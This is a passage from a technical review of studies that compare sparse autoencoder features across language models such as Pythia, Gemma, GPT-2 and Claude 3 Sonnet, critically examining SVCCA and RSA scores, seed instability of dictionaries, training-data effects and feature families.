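| Tuesday, Paris | 1.15 | 1.15 | 1.15 | 0.68 |
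| Monday, Paris | 1.41 | 1.41 | 0.35 | 1.02 |
| Tuesday, France | 1.73 | 1.73 | 0.85 | 0.45 |
| Monday, France | 1.88 | 1.88 | 1.88 | 0.73 |
| RSA against A | | 1 | −0.03 | 0.71 |

In the fourth column, B's space is unchanged, but a matching error pairs A's Tuesday with B's Paris and A's Paris with B's Tuesday, so RSA falls to about zero. A low score can therefore come from bad pairing as well as from a real difference in arrangement.

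In the last column, the pairing is correct but B's vertical axis has shrunk to a fifth of its length. This changes the order of the distances and lowers RSA to 0.71. SVCCA still gives a perfect score if it keeps both directions, because stretching the axis back restores the match. If it keeps only the leading direction of each space, it gives 0.83.

### From dictionaries to surviving pairs

Lan and colleagues compared a dictionary from each available layer of one model with a dictionary from each available layer of another. They used existing dictionaries with 32,768 latents per layer for Pythia and 16,384 for Gemma. Each comparison followed these steps:

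1. Run both models on the same web text, about 30,000 tokens for Pythia and 22,500 for Gemma, and give each latent in one dictionary its best match in the other.
2. Look at the five tokens on which each latent fires most strongly. Discard the pair if any of them is a punctuation mark, a space, a line break or a padding token.
3. Keep the pair only if the two latents have at least one of these top tokens in common.
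4. Remove many-to-one matches, so that no latent has more than one partner. The revised paper also removes pairs with an activation correlation below 0.1.
5. Put the decoder directions of the remaining pairs in matching order, and calculate SVCCA and RSA.
6. Shuffle the partners at random, recalculate the scores, and repeat to find out what arbitrary pairings of the same latents would give.

About 20% of the pairs typically remain after filtering. The share varies between layers, from 6% to 23% in the Pythia comparison and from 8% to 28% between the two generations of Gemma. For layer 3 of Pythia-70m and layer 5 of Pythia-160m, the token filters left 8,170 of 32,768 pairs, and removing many-to-one matches left 4,796.

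Lan and colleagues removed the punctuation latents because they noticed that these lowered the scores. They suspect that punctuation latents are often matched incorrectly. Attention can move information about a sentence to its final exclamation mark, so one latent that fires there might represent a name in the sentence while its partner represents food. If little text is used for matching, both could activate most strongly on exclamation marks and be paired.

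The small sample is a weakness for the other latents too. A latent that fires once in every 10,000 tokens would fire only two or three times in the Gemma sample, which is too few for a reliable correlation. Wang and colleagues used a million tokens to compare Pythia and Mamba. When Lan and colleagues tripled the Pythia sample to 90,000 tokens, they got similar SVCCA scores apart from one outlying layer. The overall pattern therefore doesn't seem to depend on the small sample, but individual pairs may still be wrong.

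### Results across sizes and generations

Pythia-70m has 6 layers and a width of 512, while Pythia-160m has 12 layers and a width of 768. For almost every pair of layers after layer 0, both SVCCA and RSA scores were higher than for nearly all of the 100 random pairings, with p-values between 0 and 0.01. Layers 2 and 3 of the smaller model most resembled layers 4 to 7 of the larger one. The smaller model's last layer most resembled the larger model's later layers.

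Gemma-1-2B and Gemma-2-2B are similar in size but come from different generations, with different architectures. Their middle layers again had the highest scores. The last layer of Gemma-1, layer 17, was most similar to the later layers of Gemma-2, while layer 2 of Gemma-2 had little in common with any layer of Gemma-1. Scores for layer 0 were never significant in either family.

The largest difference in size is between Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B. For layer 11 of the smaller model and layer 21 of the larger, Lan and colleagues report an SVCCA score of 0.70, compared with 0.009 for random pairs. The RSA score was 0.195. Latents from models that differ more than fourfold in parameter count can therefore match strongly by SVCCA but weakly by RSA.

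Son, Rathore and colleagues (2025) compared the same two Gemma models in *Semantic Convergence*. SVCCA peaked at 0.73 between layer 14 of the smaller model and layer 19 of the larger, and stayed between 0.64 and 0.71 for neighbouring middle layers. It was about 0.35 in early layers and averaged 0.37 for layer 39 of the larger model. RSA peaked at 0.22 and was below 0.08 at the edges. Allowing several latents to share a partner lowered the highest SVCCA score slightly, to 0.69.

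These results closely match those of Lan and colleagues, but they are better seen as a repeat than as independent evidence, because Son and colleagues reused the method almost unchanged. One change was to build one-to-one pairs by repeatedly taking the unmatched pair with the highest correlation. They also used ready-made dictionaries, very probably from the same public collection, so a flaw in the method or a quirk of those dictionaries would affect both studies. Son and colleagues averaged their results over five runs that varied by less than 0.02, but every run used the same dictionaries, so this shows only that the matching procedure is stable.

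Son and colleagues conclude that researchers could build interpretability tools on the smaller Gemma and use them "unchanged" on the larger one, but that doesn't follow. The models have different widths, so researchers would at least need a map between their spaces, and a high SVCCA score doesn't show how well such a map would work.

Lan and colleagues suggest that middle layers match best because early layers have little conceptual content and late layers are too specialised. Another possible reason is that the filters leave different kinds of latents at different depths. In the Gemma comparison, 1,266 to 1,883 pairs remained after filtering for layer 17 of the older model, compared with as many as 4,650 for layer 10, so the scores for different layers come from differently selected samples.

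### Concept groups

Lan and colleagues also tested smaller groups of latents, each about one subject, which they call semantic subspaces. They had GPT-4 list keywords for subjects such as emotions and countries, and removed ambiguous words by hand. They put a latent in a group if one of the group's keywords was among the latent's top five tokens. They then paired latents within each group and compared the score with those from 1,000 random shuffles of the same group.

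The table compares layer 3 of Pythia-70m with layer 5 of Pythia-160m, and layer 12 of Gemma-1-2B with layer 14 of Gemma-2-2B. The "random" columns show the average SVCCA score after shuffling.

| Group | Pythia pairs | SVCCA | Random | RSA | Gemma pairs | SVCCA | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time | 228 | 0.59 | 0.05 | 0.10 | 228 | 0.46 | 0.06 |
| Calendar | 126 | 0.65 | 0.07 | 0.09 | 105 | 0.54 | 0.07 |
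| Nature | 46 | 0.50 | 0.12 | 0.22 | 51 | 0.30 | 0.11 |
| Countries | 32 | 0.72 | 0.14 | 0.10 | 21 | 0.39 | 0.17 |
| People and roles | 31 | 0.50 | 0.15 | 0.18 | 36 | 0.66 | 0.15 |
| Emotions | 24 | 0.83 | 0.15 | 0.46 | 35 | 0.60 | 0.12 |

In Pythia, all six groups pass by both measures. In Gemma, five pass by SVCCA, but the countries group fails, with a score of 0.39 and a p-value of 0.07. This is weak evidence that the two Gemma models arrange countries differently, because the group has only 21 pairs, and with so few, chance alone often produces fairly high scores. The nature group scores lower, at 0.30, but passes with a p-value of 0.01 because it has 51 pairs.

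The groups are also not fully distinct. Calendar is a subset of time, so those two rows are not independent evidence. In the emotions group for Pythia-70m, the keywords with the most latents were "free" and "pain", with four each, and "free" often has nothing to do with emotion. The test may show mainly that latents for the same word lie close together in both models. This could also help explain why a group of 32 month-name latents in Pythia had an RSA score of 0.76, far above the other groups, since there are only twelve months and several latents probably shared one.

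Lan and colleagues also compared each group with random sets of latents of the same size. Every group passed at every layer, but the test was easy to pass because latents were paired only within a random set drawn from each dictionary, so most of their real counterparts would have been missing. A stricter test, which Lan and colleagues propose but did not run, would compare each group with the same number of well-matched pairs from the whole dictionary, regardless of subject. Without it, we can't tell whether latents about one subject match better than other well-matched latents.

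When Son and colleagues combined groups, emotions with time scored 0.62 and nature with people scored 0.63, both at layer 10 of each Gemma-2 model. Countries with people scored only 0.03, at layer 10 of the smaller model and layer 19 of the larger. Son and colleagues explain this by saying that some subjects go together naturally and others don't. But it is hard to see why nature and people would combine more naturally than countries and people, and the layers differed too. They also report a puzzling p-value of 0.02 for countries with people. That pair's score is below the random average of 0.13, so the p-value can't be evidence of unusually high similarity.

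Son and colleagues also tried phrases that joined an emotion word to a time word. Layer 6 of the smaller model scored 0.27 with layer 2 of the larger model and 0.53 with layer 10. They took this as a sign that early layers represent whole phrases better than single words. They tested only one combination of subjects, so this is at most a lead for further work.

### What a low p-value rules out

Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, set out how such a shuffling test works. If $K$ is the number of shuffles, the p-value is

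$$p = \frac{1 + \#\{\text{shuffles that score at least as high as the real pairing}\}}{K+1}.$$

With 100 shuffles, the p-value can't fall below about 0.01, so an entry of zero in Lan and colleagues' results means only that no shuffle scored as high as the real pairing. The null hypothesis is that the two sets are unrelated. Rejecting it shows that the pairing carries some information about geometry, but not how much. With several thousand pairs, even a very weak relationship would be significant, so the size of the score is more informative than the p-value.

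A match in coarse structure could also produce a high score. Suppose each dictionary has 1,000 latents for computer code in one region and 1,000 for ordinary prose in another, and each latent is paired with a random latent of the same type from the other model. Almost every pair is wrong, but the leading direction in each space separates code from prose, so SVCCA on that direction would be close to 1. A full shuffle would mix code with prose and score near zero. The p-value would therefore be tiny even though the latents within each region didn't correspond.

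The concept-group test is stricter in this respect because it shuffles partners only among latents about the same subject. A split between code and prose therefore can't explain the score of 0.83 for emotion latents in Pythia, although smaller clusters, such as the four latents for "pain", still could.

Gröger and colleagues show that searching many layer pairs can also inflate scores, for the same reason that searching many candidate latents does. This is unlikely to account for the Gemma-2 result, because Son and colleagues' random averages were all between 0.005 and 0.034, and no search over a few dozen layer pairs would raise scores that low to 0.70. Because of the search, however, 0.70 and 0.73 describe some of the best-matching layers, not the models as a whole.

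The comparison between real and random pairings is fair because the filters select pairs by how the latents fire, not by their geometry, and the random scores come from the same filtered latents. But the filters remove about 80% of the pairs, so the result applies only to latents that fire on content words and share a top token with their partner.

Those excluded pairs could include matching errors, noise from SAE training and features that only one model has, but also some of the most interesting shared features. Lan and colleagues acknowledge that a latent that peaks on punctuation may represent something about the whole preceding sentence, and the filter would remove it even if both models had it. The choice of filter also has a large effect on the score. In a check on two dictionaries for the same one-layer model, removing latents for full stops and padding raised SVCCA from 0.73 to 0.94,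 while filtering out seven randomly chosen tokens made no difference.

### Why SVCCA is high and RSA is low

SVCCA is the more lenient measure because it allows stretching, but the number of directions it keeps probably matters more. Lan and colleagues do not state this number, though it can't have been close to the full width of the models. *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* showed that CCA cannot measure similarity meaningfully when a space has more dimensions than there are data points, which here are pairs of latents. The countries group in Pythia has 32 pairs in spaces of 512 and 768 dimensions, so CCA on all the dimensions could find a perfect match for any pairing. The random scores would then be near 1, but they average 0.14.

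The random scores suggest that SVCCA may have compared only one direction from each model. For two unrelated directions and $n$ pairs, the expected absolute correlation is about $\sqrt{2/(\pi n)}$. That gives 0.05 for 228 pairs, 0.12 for 46 and 0.14 for 32, which match the random averages for the time, nature and countries groups in Pythia. The other groups are also close. This evidence is indirect, but if SVCCA did compare single directions, a score of 0.70 means that the paired latents line up well along the main axis of variation in each model, and that hundreds or thousands of other dimensions were not tested.

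RSA uses every distance between latents within a model, which comes to 6.3 million per model for the 3,553 pairs that survived between layer 12 of Gemma-1-2B and layer 14 of Gemma-2-2B. Most of these distances are between unrelated latents, such as "Tuesday" and "enzyme", whose directions are likely to be nearly perpendicular in a space with thousands of dimensions. If the directions were completely random, about 95% of the distances in Gemma-2-2B would lie between 1.38 and 1.44, and their order would depend on tiny differences that would not be expected to recur in another model. RSA gives the distances between unrelated latents as much weight as the few between closely related ones, so it could be low even if both models grouped related latents in the same way.

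A low RSA score is weaker evidence of a difference between models than it appears, because even Gemma-1-2B and its instruction-tuned version scored only 0.25 at layer 12, with an SVCCA score of 0.84. By comparison, 0.195 is fairly high for two models of very different sizes. RSA is still needed alongside SVCCA. The countries group in Pythia scored 0.72 by SVCCA and 0.10 by RSA, which suggests that the models share one broad contrast among countries but little of the finer arrangement.

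Comparing nearest neighbours would help to settle this. For each latent, researchers would list the ten closest latents in its own dictionary and count how many have partners on the corresponding list in the other model. Gröger and colleagues found that the expected overlap by chance is $k/(n-1)$ for $k$ neighbours and $n$ items, or about 0.3% for ten neighbours among 3,553 latents. Unlike the chance level of CCA, this doesn't grow with model width.

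Two studies give some reason to expect a positive result. Gröger and colleagues compared how vision and language models represent the same inputs. After they corrected for chance, most of the apparent convergence in overall structure disappeared, but agreement about which inputs are near each other remained. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) found that neighbour agreement between models is generally higher for SAE latents than for the original activations, especially across different kinds of data. But both studies compared inputs, and neither Lan and colleagues nor Son and colleagues measured the neighbours of decoder directions.

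### Why latents that fire together can differ in geometry

Lan and colleagues found that a set of pairs with an average activation correlation of about 0.6 could have an SVCCA score as low as 0.03. One cause is that several latents can be matched to the same partner. For layer 2 of Pythia-70m and layer 3 of Pythia-160m, removing these many-to-one matches raised SVCCA from 0.03 to 0.35. If hundreds of latents have the same partner, $Y$ contains hundreds of identical rows, while the matching rows of $X$ point in many directions. The repeated row can then dominate the leading direction of $Y$, and $X$ would have no equivalent direction.

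A score based on one or a few directions could also change abruptly if two models share the same contrasts but differ in which one varies most. Both models might separate people from places and the past from the future, but one might vary most along the first contrast and the other along the second. Their leading directions would then be almost unrelated. This might explain isolated low scores such as the 0.03 for countries with people.

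SVCCA and RSA compare decoder directions, but a latent's firing also depends on its encoder weights. *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* (2026) reports that the gap Nanda found between encoder and decoder directions in a small model also exists in much larger ones. In Gemma-2-9B, the average cosine similarity between a latent's encoder and decoder vectors is about 0.8 in most layers but about 0.55 in early ones. In Llama-3.1-8B, the average is well below the Gemma values. Two latents could therefore detect the same thing while their decoder directions relate differently to the rest of their dictionaries.

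The early layers of Gemma-2 fit this explanation. Son and colleagues found some of their highest activation correlations between layer 2 of both models and between layer 6 of both, but SVCCA scores were much lower in early layers than in middle ones. Latents in early layers often respond to single words, so they easily fire together. The encoder–decoder gap in early layers can't explain another case, in which layer 22 of the smaller model and layer 39 of the larger had one of the highest correlations even though layer 39 had low SVCCA scores.

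## How much of the mismatch comes from the dictionaries

If a latent has no partner in another model's dictionary, the other model may lack the feature, or its dictionary may have missed the feature, split it among several latents or merged it with something else. Researchers can estimate how often dictionaries cause such mismatches by training two of them on the same model. Any disagreement must then come from the dictionaries, because the underlying features are identical. This same-model baseline is roughly the most agreement we could expect between two different models, even if they had the same features. There are also false matches, where latents match only because both models processed the same text.

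### Two dictionaries for one model

In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained two dictionaries of 32,768 latents on an MLP layer of Pythia-160M. They used the same eight billion tokens in the same order for both and changed only the random seed, which sets the starting weights. Since both dictionaries describe the same activation space, they could compare the latents' directions directly.

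A latent counted as shared only if it had the same partner in two one-to-one pairings and a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 with that partner in both. One pairing maximized the total cosine similarity between encoder directions, and the other did the same for decoder directions. Only 42% of latents met these conditions. For dictionaries of 131,000 latents on an MLP layer of Llama 3 8B, the share was 30%.

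These low figures don't depend much on the one-to-one pairing, because matching each latent to its nearest neighbour gave almost the same share. Training more dictionaries reduced the unmatched share only slowly. With nine seeds, about 35% of the latents in a typical dictionary still had no counterpart in any of the other eight.

Many of the unshared latents had clear meanings. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and a language model using that description to predict where the latent would fire scored 0.865 out of 1. The latent paired with it in the other dictionary responded to characters inside longer, often non-English words. A latent can therefore be easy to interpret and still be absent from another dictionary for the same model.

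For activation correlations, the baseline is 0.77, the median best match between the two Qwen3 dictionaries that Ognev and colleagues trained from different seeds. The dictionaries were equally good at reconstruction, with explained variances within 0.001 of each other, so the disagreement does not mean one was badly trained.

The median of 0.45 across four model families looks less low against this baseline. It is 0.55 short of a perfect correlation, but two dictionaries for the same model are already 0.23 short, about two fifths as much. In Wang and colleagues' comparison of Pythia and Mamba, the average best match was 0.319 short of 1, and a second dictionary for the same Pythia was 0.194 short, about three fifths as much. Correlations don't divide neatly into causes, and the Qwen3 figure comes from a single pair of seeds. Still, the dictionaries seem to account for a large part of the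 mismatch in both experiments.

The baseline may even understate how much of the mismatch comes from the dictionaries. Paulo and Belrose trained both dictionaries on the same data in the same order, which probably made them more alike. Dictionaries from different research groups usually differ in their training text and settings as well as their seeds.

Training dictionaries with the same random seed can also inflate their agreement. Google DeepMind's interpretability team told Paulo and Belrose that it used one seed for every dictionary in Gemma Scope, its public collection for Gemma 2. Lan and colleagues also used this collection. The shared seed matters most for dictionaries of the same shape, such as those for neighbouring layers of one model. It is less likely to explain the similarity between Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B, because the models' different widths would give their dictionaries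 different starting weights.

### Width, sparsity and the type of dictionary

Paulo and Belrose found that the share of latents that recurred across seeds fell as they added latents or allowed more of them to be active at once, and rose with longer training. It was also higher for dictionaries trained with an L1 penalty than for TopK dictionaries. Earlier studies had reported that more than 90% of latents recurred across seeds in GPT-2, but they used smaller dictionaries with an L1 penalty.

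In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) measured these effects with many more seeds. For their main experiment, they trained 96 TopK dictionaries on layer 7 of GPT-2, each with 16,384 latents. For each latent in one dictionary, they counted how many of the other 95 had a latent whose decoder cosine similarity to it was at least 0.7. They called a latent stable if it recurred in at least 95% of the other dictionaries and unstable if it recurred in at most 5%. The table shows how the shares of stable and unstable latents vary across dictionary types. One of these types, JumpReLU, learns a separate activation threshold for each latent.

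| Dictionary | Active latents per token | Explained variance | Stable | Unstable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with L1 penalty | 62 | 0.833 | 81.0% | 0.3% |
| TopK | 32 | 0.862 | 61.9% | 5.3% |
| TopK | 64 | 0.892 | 52.2% | 9.8% |
| TopK | 80 | 0.902 | 49.9% | 11.8% |
| JumpReLU | 58 | 0.884 | 62.0% | 3.4% |
| JumpReLU | 93 | 0.902 | 60.2% | 3.8% |

With about the same number of active latents, the L1 dictionary is much more reproducible than the TopK one but reconstructs activations less accurately. In TopK dictionaries, allowing more active latents improves reconstruction but makes the latents less reproducible, probably because there are more ways to reconstruct the same activation and the starting weights have more influence on which one training finds.

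*Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders* (Lim, Dasari and colleagues, 2026) reports an extreme case, using sparse autoencoders trained on Pythia-70m with three random seeds. With 64 active latents per token, about 64% of latents recurred in both other dictionaries. That share fell to 56% with 128 active latents and to 3% with 256. Most latents at 256 hardly ever fired, but even among the rest, only about 16% were stable. The model's residual stream is 512 numbers wide, so a limit of 256 active latents hardly requires a sparse solution.

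The effect of width is less consistent than Paulo and Belrose's results suggest. When Gerasimov and colleagues increased the dictionary size from 16,384 to 65,536 latents, the share of stable latents fell from 68% to 51% in layer 18 of Gemma-2-2B but rose from 42% to 63% in layer 4 of Pythia-160M. A baseline from one model, layer or dictionary size therefore can't safely be used for another. Ideally, researchers would train a second dictionary for each model they compare, with the same settings as the first.

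### Dictionaries trained on too little text

Lan and colleagues trained two dictionaries on Pythia-70m from different seeds, using 100 million tokens. The average SVCCA score between matching layers was only 0.376, far below the 0.70 they had found between layers of Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B. The gap probably comes from the quality of the dictionaries, since the ready-made Pythia ones in their main experiment had used 8.2 billion tokens, about 80 times as many. The scores therefore don't show that the two Gemma models are more alike than Pythia-70m is to itself.

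With so little text, many latents fire too rarely to settle into a consistent direction. Lan and colleagues allowed 32 of 32,768 latents to be active at a time, so the average latent fired once in 1,024 tokens, or about 98,000 times during training. A latent that fired a hundredth as often would have fired fewer than 1,000 times, and its final direction may still depend heavily on its starting direction.

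A dictionary can reconstruct activations well and still have this problem. The dictionaries trained on 100 million tokens explained 70% to 82% of the variance, yet only about 2% to 4% of their latent pairs typically survived the filters, compared with 20% to 30% for the ready-made dictionaries. The 0.376 therefore applies only to the small part of each dictionary that remained after filtering.

In *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026) studied this gap directly. They trained dictionaries on Gemma-2-2B with 5, 25 and 50 million tokens and used Paulo and Belrose's rule to compare each with a dictionary trained on 500 million.

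| Training tokens | Shared, BatchTopK | Shared, ReLU |
|---|---|---|
| 5 million | 2.2% | 28.4% |
| 25 million | 16.9% | 41.1% |
| 50 million | 28.9% | 47.3% |

BatchTopK limits the number of active latents across a batch of tokens instead of for each token. Reconstruction was only modestly worse with 5 million tokens than with 500 million, so the benefit of more tokens diminishes quickly for reconstruction, but not for recovering individual latents. Most latents in the smallest BatchTopK dictionary had a recognisable counterpart, with matching by encoder and by decoder giving the same partner for 67% of them. But the decoder directions of matched latents had an average cosine similarity of only 0.454.

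These runs probably shared their starting weights. Of the three matched pairs Ghosh and colleagues describe in detail, two have the same index number in both dictionaries, which would be very unlikely with independent seeds. If the runs did share starting weights, dictionaries with different seeds might agree even less. The experiment also has no second dictionary trained on 500 million tokens, so it doesn't show the highest share the smaller dictionaries could have reached.

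More text improves agreement but doesn't make it complete. Gerasimov and colleagues trained GPT-2 dictionaries on 10 million to 10 billion tokens. The unstable share fell at first, then levelled off at about 8%. The amount of text needed also depends on the model and the data. Lan and colleagues trained two dictionaries on a one-layer model of simple children's stories with only about 120 million tokens each, and paired latents had an average cosine similarity of 0.9.

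### Splitting, absorption and canonical units

Dictionaries can also disagree because they divide the same features differently. In feature splitting, a larger dictionary has several specific latents where a smaller one has a single general latent, as with the base64 latents that Bricken and colleagues found. Splitting can also occur between dictionaries of the same size if one has more latents for a subject than the other.

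Feature absorption is harder to notice. Paulo and Belrose describe an example from Chanin and colleagues in which a dictionary has one latent for words that start with L and another for the token "lion". The general latent should fire on "lion" but may not, because the specific one already represents the fact that the word starts with L.

The sparsity penalty encourages this. Suppose the model represents "starts with L" and "lion" as perpendicular directions $f_L$ and $f_{\text{lion}}$ of length one, and that its activation on "lion" is their sum. Two separate latents can rebuild it with an activation of 1 each, for an L1 penalty of 2. But a single latent with the combined direction

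$$d = \frac{f_L + f_{\text{lion}}}{\sqrt{2}}$$

can rebuild it perfectly with an activation of $\sqrt{2}$, for a penalty of only 1.41. In a TopK dictionary, the combined latent saves one of the limited places for active latents.

Absorption lowers the correlation between latents that represent the same feature. Suppose a text of 1,000 tokens has ten that start with L, including "lion" twice and "London" twice. One dictionary absorbs "lion" and the other absorbs "London", so their latents for words starting with L each fire on eight tokens, but only six of those tokens are the same. If the latents fire equally strongly each time, their correlation is about 0.75, even though the models represent the feature in the same way.

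Absorption is probably not the main reason that dictionaries trained with different seeds learn different features. Paulo and Belrose point out that absorption tends to increase with longer training, but so does the agreement between seeds. They found no absorption in their own dictionaries, although researchers had mostly used the available test on the residual stream, and it may not work well on MLP layers. Ghosh and colleagues found that dictionaries trained on less text often had less absorption than the one trained on 500 million tokens, even though they were much less reproducible.

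Splitting also raises the question of which dictionary size is right. In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) tested whether any dictionary provides a canonical set of units, meaning a unique and complete list of features that can't be broken down further. In one test, they moved latents from a larger dictionary into a smaller one. Some could replace latents that behaved similarly, but others added information the smaller dictionary lacked and improved its performance, which showed that it was incomplete.

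The other test trained a second SAE on the decoder directions of the first. Latents from a large dictionary often broke down into combinations of latents from a smaller one. For instance, a large dictionary might have a latent for French legal text where a smaller one has separate latents for French and for law. Neither dictionary would be wrong, but a search for matching latents would find poor matches for all three.

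The number of matched latents between two models depends on how finely each dictionary divides the activations, so no single count is correct. A latent with no match at one dictionary size may have one at another. Leask and colleagues show that an SAE's latents are not a reliable list of a model's features, but their results don't rule out that the model has a definite set of features.

### What recurs from seed to seed

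The disagreement between seeds follows a clear pattern. In Gerasimov and colleagues' main experiment, a latent recurred in about 75% of the other dictionaries on average, but latents tended to recur in either almost all of them or almost none.

The unstable latents fired on 0.18% of tokens, compared with 0.44% for the stable ones. They often responded to fragments of words, such as "Tor" or "wr" at the start of a word, while the stable ones more often responded to phrases or grammatical constructions. The unstable latents also mattered less to the model. Removing them barely affected reconstruction or next-token prediction, even when the researchers removed four times as many to make up for how rarely they fire. A count that gives every latent equal weight can therefore exaggerate how much of a model's activity lacks a counterpart.

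Gerasimov and colleagues suggest that many unstable latents come from dictionaries dividing the same region of activation space in different ways. They tested the idea on artificial data with 100 known features in 32 dimensions. Eighty pointed in general directions, and the other 20 lay in the same plane. The dictionaries recovered the first group almost perfectly with every seed. The features in the plane reappeared only about 25% of the time, although the dictionaries still partly recovered the plane itself. Many sets of directions can describe points in a plane about equally well, so the seed can determine which set a dictionary learns.

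In GPT-2, the unstable latents from one seed also occupied much the same subspace as those from another. But this subspace was large, covering about 450 to 500 of the model's 768 dimensions by the researchers' measure of effective dimension, compared with about 620 for an equal number of stable latents. Overlap between subspaces this large is much less specific than a shared plane. Gerasimov and colleagues acknowledge that their results don't prove that every unstable latent arises this way.

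In apparent contrast, Lim and colleagues found that latents with higher neighbour crowding were more likely to recur. They defined neighbour crowding as the average cosine similarity between a latent's decoder direction and those of its ten nearest neighbours in the same dictionary. They had expected isolated latents to be the most stable, since a crowded region should leave more freedom to choose different directions.

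A latent in a crowded region could pass the 0.7 threshold by matching a neighbour of its true counterpart, so Lim and colleagues compared when the latents fire. The median activation correlation between stable latents and their best matches was 0.90, compared with at most 0.03 for their second-best matches. The crowded latents therefore seem to be the same units, learned again from a different starting point.

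Both findings can be true. A subspace of several hundred dimensions can hold many directions that are far apart, so unstable latents could share one without being close together. The studies also used different models, and neither measured both properties on the same latents.

Crowding could help researchers who have only one dictionary per model predict which latents are stable. Given one stable and one unstable latent, crowding alone ranks the stable one higher 82% of the time, compared with 61% for firing frequency. A classifier using six such measurements reaches 87%. When Lim and colleagues trained it on Pythia-70m and applied it to Pythia-410m, it reached 82%, compared with 83% for a classifier trained on Pythia-410m itself. It also worked on GPT-2, reaching 77%, but only after they rescaled the measurements for that model.

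A missing match in another model is better evidence of a real difference between the models when the latent is likely to recur across seeds in its own model. Lan and colleagues and Ognev and colleagues did not separate such latents from the rest. Gerasimov and colleagues also showed that researchers can build a dictionary mainly from recurring latents. They pooled the latents from several seeds, removed near-duplicates and kept the ones that recurred most. After brief further training, the new dictionary reconstructed activations about as well as an ordinary one. Comparing two models with such dictionaries would remove much of the disagreement due to seeds, but would require training several dictionaries for each model.

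### Matches that come from the text

Some matches may be weak evidence of what either model has learned. As Lan and colleagues describe, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on transformers with random weights, which had learned nothing from text. Many of the latents were still interpretable, though they tended to respond to simple things such as a single token.

Bricken and colleagues found similar single-token latents in their scrambled transformer. Any one word is absent from most positions in a text, and even a transformer with random weights gives each token its own vector. An SAE can therefore learn a latent for a word simply because the word produces a distinctive pattern of activity.

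Lan and colleagues tested for this by comparing dictionaries from the trained Pythia-70m with dictionaries from a copy with random weights everywhere except the embedding layer, which turns tokens into vectors. The dictionaries for the randomised copy explained 63% to 80% of the variance, nearly as much as those for the trained model. But the SVCCA and RSA scores between the two sets of dictionaries were very low, which they took as a sign that their method detects structure the model has learned.

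The control is weak, however, because only about 330 of the 32,768 pairs (1%) passed the filters. These dictionaries were also trained on just 100 million tokens, so even two dictionaries for the trained model matched poorly. Some of the low similarity must therefore come from the dictionaries rather than the random weights.

The comparison also pairs a trained model with a random one, so it doesn't show how well two random models would match. That match would measure the agreement that text and architecture could produce without learning.

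Gerasimov and colleagues provide better evidence that learning matters. They trained dictionaries from many seeds on a GPT-2 with random weights and found that very few latents were stable, whereas in the ordinary GPT-2 a large share were stable over a wide range of similarity thresholds. Automatic descriptions of the random model's latents could still score highly, so they would not have revealed this instability. If dictionaries for one random model hardly agree, text alone is less likely to explain widespread agreement between trained models. But this test compared decoder directions, and latents with different directions might still fire on the same words.

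The single-word latents remain the most doubtful, yet they are among those that matched best between Pythia and Mamba. Wang and colleagues used random dictionaries as a baseline, which controlled for chance matches among many candidates, but those dictionaries had not learned any latents from the text. A direct control would be to train dictionaries on randomised versions of both models and match them in the same way. Matches between the trained models would then be evidence of shared learning only to the extent that they exceeded those between the randomised models.

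## Feature families that recur in large dictionaries

Matching latents one by one requires running two models on the same text and, ideally, training several dictionaries for each. For large models, researchers often have to rely on weaker evidence. They look through a new dictionary and find latents similar to those reported in a different model, such as latents for countries, errors in code or particular languages. A group of latents for related concepts is called a feature family, and some families recur across many dictionaries. How strong this evidence is depends on how researchers found and named the latents.

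### Three dictionaries for Claude 3 Sonnet

In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) described many of the best-known families. They trained three dictionaries on residual stream activations from halfway through Claude 3 Sonnet, then Anthropic's mid-sized commercial model. On average, fewer than 300 latents were active on a token, and each dictionary explained at least 65% of the variance. Many latents in the two larger dictionaries were dead, meaning they never activated on a sample of ten million tokens.

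| Latents | Dead | Live latents (approximate) | Latents for San Francisco |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,048,576 | 2% | 1 million | 1 |
| 4,194,304 | 35% | 2.7 million | 2 |
| 33,554,432 | 65% | 12 million | 11 |

The last column is an example of feature splitting, and the more specific latents have decoder directions close to that of the original latent. A larger dictionary can also add features that a smaller one lacks. The two larger dictionaries have a group of earthquake latents near the San Francisco ones, while the smallest has nothing related to earthquakes in that region.

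To explore the neighbourhood of a latent, Templeton and colleagues listed the latents whose decoder directions had the highest cosine similarity to its own. They found latents for Alcatraz and the Presidio, both in San Francisco, close to a latent for the Golden Gate Bridge. Latents for Lake Tahoe and Yosemite were farther away, and those for tourist attractions in other countries, such as the Isle of Skye, were farther still. A latent for immunology had separate clusters around it for weakened immune systems, particular diseases and vaccines, with legal immunity at some distance from the rest. Latents for related subjects therefore tend to be closer together, at least in the neighbourhoods the researchers chose to describe.

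### Which concepts get their own latent

A dictionary can have latents for some places and lack them for many others. To measure coverage, Templeton and colleagues gave Sonnet short phrases such as "The physicist Richard Feynman" and took the five latents that fired most strongly on the last token. Sonnet wrote a description of each latent, and a person judged whether any of the descriptions was specific to the concept. Sonnet could list every London borough when asked, but even the largest dictionary had latents for only about 60% of them.

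Coverage depended on how often a concept appears in text. The researchers tested 100 to 200 concepts in each of four categories: chemical elements, cities, animals, and fruits and vegetables. Common concepts nearly always had a latent and rare ones usually didn't, while larger dictionaries reached rarer concepts. If $n_{\text{live}}$ is the number of live latents, the frequency at which a concept had an even chance of having its own latent was slightly below

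$$f_{50} \approx \frac{1}{n_{\text{live}}}.$$

For the largest dictionary, this is about once in 12 million tokens. A concept that appears once in a billion tokens would need a dictionary with roughly a billion live latents.

This matters for comparing models, because a difference in dictionary size alone can change which members of a family appear. Some of the Gemma dictionaries that Lan and colleagues compared had only 16,384 latents. If the same rule held for them, a concept would need to appear about once in 16,000 tokens to have an even chance of getting a latent. That is a long extrapolation, to a different model and a dictionary 1/64 the size of the smallest in the original test, but it suggests that a small dictionary might have a latent for Canada and none for Rwanda, even if the model represents both.

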